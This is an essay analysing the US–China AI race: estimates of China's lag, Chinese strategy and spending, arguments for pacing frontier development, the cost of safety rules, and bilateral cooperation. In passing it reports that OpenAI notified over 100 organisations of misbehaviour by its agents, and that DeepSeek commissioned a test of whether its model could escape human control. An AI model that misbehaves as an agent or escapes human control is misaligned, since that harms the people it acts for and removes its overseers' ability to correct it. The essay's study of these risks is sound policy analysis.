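How we should judge the labs depends partly on how far behind China is in AI, and the gap is less than ten years. If the race is real, a lab that hurries because of China is responding to facts, and would have the same reason to hurry if politicians said nothing about it. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and a manager who knows this cuts three weeks from a testing schedule. If speeches then convince the manager that the gap is only six weeks, and the manager cuts five weeks in total, the rhetoric caused the additional two-week cut.

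The race account claims that Chinese labs are close behind, that the Chinese government wants to reach AGI first, that the winner gains a lasting advantage, and that a country that slows down alone will lose that advantage. Some of these claims could be true without the others.

### The case for a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness makes the strongest claim about the value of a lead, predicting that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Nobody has built such a system, but the hacking ability of this year's models suggests that AI can matter to armies long before superintelligence exists. The think tank Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Transformer, which is sceptical of the race account, reports that the heads of several Chinese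 companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want AGI.

Chinese models have also come much closer to American ones. In May 2023 the best American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). In March 2026 the top American model was rated 1,503 on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and the top Chinese model was rated 1,464. That 2.7% lead is slightly larger than the 1.7% lead of February 2025 that Abiri cited. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But these votes are a poor measure of how well models do long research or programming tasks, so the gap in the abilities that worry governments may be larger.

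In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to Chris McGuire (*The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations). Estimates of the American lead have grown since then. Western experts generally put it at about six months in September (Volz and Metz, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, 2026). Jake Sullivan gave the same figure in October and warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated six to nine months (*America and China*, Freedom Frequency), and Ahmed wrote that the gap could reach nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

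Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains why the gap may be widening. Chinese labs had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In November the American government and labs moved to block all three. The 90-day estimate that circulated during the argument over cryptography is therefore at the low end.

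American labs could still lose a lead of six to nine months. If they stopped for a year and Chinese labs did not, Chinese models would probably be ahead by the end, which is why Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the lead. Leavy adds that a country can also win by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that China is already ahead there. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Hal Brands is more optimistic in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), but he also says that America must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

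### China's plans and spending

The weakest part of the race account is the claim that the Chinese government is sprinting towards AGI. Its AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

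Published plans can't rule out a secret programme. But training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips, and Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race between companies, because the American government hasn't centralised computing power either and American labs race anyway.

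The Chinese government also limits its labs' purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants them to buy Chinese ones, which Wang thinks will need at least another decade to come close to the best American chips. A government that expected the next year or two to decide the race would be unlikely to accept that handicap, though one preparing for a longer contest might.

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, as MeriTalk reports from the Stanford index, which is 23 times the $12.4 billion that Futurism reports for Chinese AI. These totals leave out state money, which probably matters more in China, but companies' own spending plans also differ greatly. Alibaba intends to invest over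 $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

Supporters of the race account could reply that China has come within months of the frontier on a small budget, so spending more must do little to protect a lead. Distillation partly explains this, but it works only while there is a better model to copy. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because their government wants this.

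China is therefore a serious competitor, and American managers have good reason to worry about losing customers to Kimi or Qwen, but that worry is mostly about commercial rivalry. Managers who cut tests because they believe the Chinese state is about to reach AGI first are acting on a belief that the public evidence doesn't support.

### Whether America can afford to slow down

Even if the race is real, slowing down may not always harm the side that does it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) accepts that pacing would make AI safer and asks how it would affect American security. He uses "pacing" to mean running research on new models below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs spend on it, while people go on using existing models. He concludes that the US can do this without unacceptable harm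 to its security because its main advantage is in computing power rather than models, and China would take years to catch up in computing power.

1. America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.
2. The more research AI can do, the more a country can speed up research by adding chips. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because researchers can't do everything in parallel, this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast.
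3. American labs could therefore match China's research speed with a fraction of its computing power, or spend twice as much on research as China and still extend their lead. They could use the rest for safety and security.
4. Even with equally good models, America could run about nine times as many copies, including several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

The second step implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so a lab needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. Parrack also calculates what would happen if China put half its computing power into research and America matched that amount. If China has 1 unit and America has 9, each uses 0.5 for research, which leaves America 8.5 units for running models and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that America as a whole matches China once. If three competing American labs each used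 0.5, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

Lennart Heim made an earlier version of this argument in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicting that Chinese models would catch up but that America's greater total computing power would matter more.

Parrack adds that labs might progress just as fast at a steadier pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Slower development would also give labs time to protect their models from theft, which could erase a lead overnight. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) makes the same point, noting that in July a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and that a foreign intelligence service would presumably do better.

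Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while America could not. If five American companies shared the 9 units equally, each would have 1.8 units and would do research only about 1.3 times as fast as a single Chinese project with 1 unit. China has shown no sign of pooling so far, but it might start if its leaders came to believe that the race was about to be decided.

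Another objection is that export controls might fail. This is a serious weakness, because the nine-to-one advantage depends on the controls and their future is unclear. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and forecasts something in between. But if the controls failed, the American lead would shrink at any research speed, so the objection supports enforcing them at least as much as it supports racing. The advantage could erode for other reasons too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls America's lead in building data centres fragile because of limited electricity grids, permit rules and political opposition. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in America.

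America might also misjudge China's progress and lose its lead by accident. Spending twice as much on research as China would leave a margin for error, but only if American officials knew roughly what China was spending. Chinese labs' dependence on American models offers some protection, because if they learn by distilling those models, slower American progress gives them less to copy. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, notes that the need to coordinate with China rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls pacing at home "quite valuable despite the threat of China", though it recommends moving to international pacing as early as possible.

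Parrack's case is persuasive for the country as a whole, as long as the controls hold. But no single lab has a ninefold advantage over its American competitors, so the labs could use the national advantage for safety only if they slowed down together.

### What safety rules cost

Most safety laws require much less than pacing. In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of disclosure and testing bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which treats the race as real for the sake of argument.

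He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large lab to do the same work, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion. Testing would then add 0.1% to the cost. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for likely future rules, such as outside audits. If America can train a model 10 times as large as China's best, an extra cost of 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

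Chip export decisions have much larger effects. Alexander cited a projection by the Institute for Progress that, without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to 10 times, and legal sales of advanced chips could cut it to about 2. He found it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as David Sacks, supported those sales. Sacks believes that selling chips helps America win, but it is hard to argue that a 2% cost from safety rules is intolerable while accepting a much larger loss of computing power.

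The 1% figure is an informal guess by a few people and could be badly wrong, but the conclusion would hold even if the error were large. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and if every American lab paid the same 20% on everything, a tenfold advantage would still be more than eightfold. The estimate is less useful for judging release delays, because a lab that holds back a finished model for three months spends little on chips but uses up half of a six-month lead. Alexander's figures are therefore a good reply to companies that cite China to oppose disclosure and testing laws, but they don't show that a long delay would have little effect on the lead.

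Alexander (2026) does not want labs to stop on their own either. In *Against SURA*, he argues that if a global pause proves impossible, the leading safety-minded companies should pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and spend that time making advanced AI safe. He measures that lead against the nearest company that doesn't share their concern, which could be American. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a lab could pause alone, on the condition that it resumes training if nobody follows, and move its researchers to safety and product work meanwhile. This would delay the lab for a limited time and test whether its competitors are as determined to race as it fears.

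### What cooperation has changed

Supporters of the cooperative account say rivals can act together on a shared danger. Chinese and Western scientists have tried since 2023 to agree on what the dangers are, and governments have met at summits and in direct talks.

| Effort | Result | Known change in labs' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, including proposed limits on AI that copies or improves itself | None |
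| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | A declaration that both America and China signed | None directly |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks | Meta and xAI published their first frameworks |
| US-China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views, with no agreement | None |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | None, since it concerned armies |
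| Paris summit, February 2025 | A declaration that China signed and America did not | None |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are necessary | None so far |

The Seoul promise had the most effect. Meta and xAI had no safety frameworks before it and published them around the deadline in February 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic already had theirs, and the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu's framework a D- two years later. Promising to write documents, as the companies did, is also much easier than promising to delay a model.

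Little is known about what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which Thorbecke considers the lowest imaginable bar. But this limit resembles one that the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop in February, so it would matter if either government made it a rule.

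The two countries could build on the incident hotline and dialogue they agreed on in September. The Institute for Progress recommends that they write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. The terms would be hard to settle. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to engage on safety if America defends its lead in computing power. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America must threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Neither government has yet offered the other a specific limit on AI development, so it isn't clear which view is right.

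Chinese labs have changed more on their own than through any of these agreements. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31 models. She lists what leading Chinese companies have done recently:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
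- DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its parameters in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

Moonshot and Zhipu changed what they released or how they released it. No summit is known to have led a Chinese lab to do as much. Some of these decisions may have been commercial, since a company can charge more for a closed model and foreign customers may ask for safety reports. The Chinese government is pushing in the same direction. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, adds loss of human control to its list of risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

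These steps weaken the argument that American caution is pointless because Chinese labs will never be careful. They don't show that Chinese labs are as careful as American ones, and a company can publish a long report without delaying anything. But they support the main claim of the cooperative account, because companies and officials in a rival country have come to fear some of the same accidents without any treaty. Thorbecke thinks the Chinese government's wish to control everything gives it its own reason to prevent AI from escaping.

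### Whether race talk fulfils itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and other critics warn that a false account of a race could become true. Chinese leaders might conclude from American speeches that the United States was trying to dominate them through AGI, and speed up their own AI development in response. Chinese advocates of caution would lose influence, and Americans who had described a race would cite China's speed as proof that they had been right.

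The best direct evidence for this is a remark reported in Transformer. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan, with its opening line about global dominance, made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. The participant was well placed to know, but the remark is one unnamed person's first reaction, and the account doesn't mention any rule or test that China dropped as a result.

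Later events don't fit a strong version of the claim. The Chinese government issued the AI+ Initiative a month after the American plan and still left out AGI. Fourteen months after the American plan, the government added loss of control to its safety framework. American rhetoric clearly did not silence Chinese advocates of safeguards, though they might have achieved more, or sooner, if American officials had spoken differently.

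American policy has probably done more than American speeches to make the race real. Parekh describes how Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, has become central to China's AI industry as American chips have become harder to get. Alexander disputes that export controls caused this, arguing that China has wanted to make its own advanced technology for decades and would have tried anyway. Both can be right if the controls sped up an effort that was already under way.

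Race talk has also made cooperation politically riskier for American politicians. When Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote at the time that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet Bessent himself described the agreement with Xi in November, so his view of the race did not stop him from taking part in talks.

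If American race talk weakens cautious people in China, American calls for caution should help them, as Alexander has suggested. China's public response to Amodei's September essay, however, was hostile. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and Mike Johnson both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving and wanted their competitors to slow down, but he predicted that no company would really do so. A Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

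A state newspaper has obvious reasons to present an American proposal this way, and Ma was partly wrong, since OpenAI paused training four days later. But the criticism is fair for part of Amodei's plan. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and a slowdown that would end before China caught up. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as an offer to cooperate on condition that China stays behind. Bauschard asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and the Global Times reply suggests that China would not trust America.

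Chinese labs were less hostile than the newspaper to the idea of a shared danger. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has since said that AI that improves itself will require international cooperation to keep "all the world" safe.
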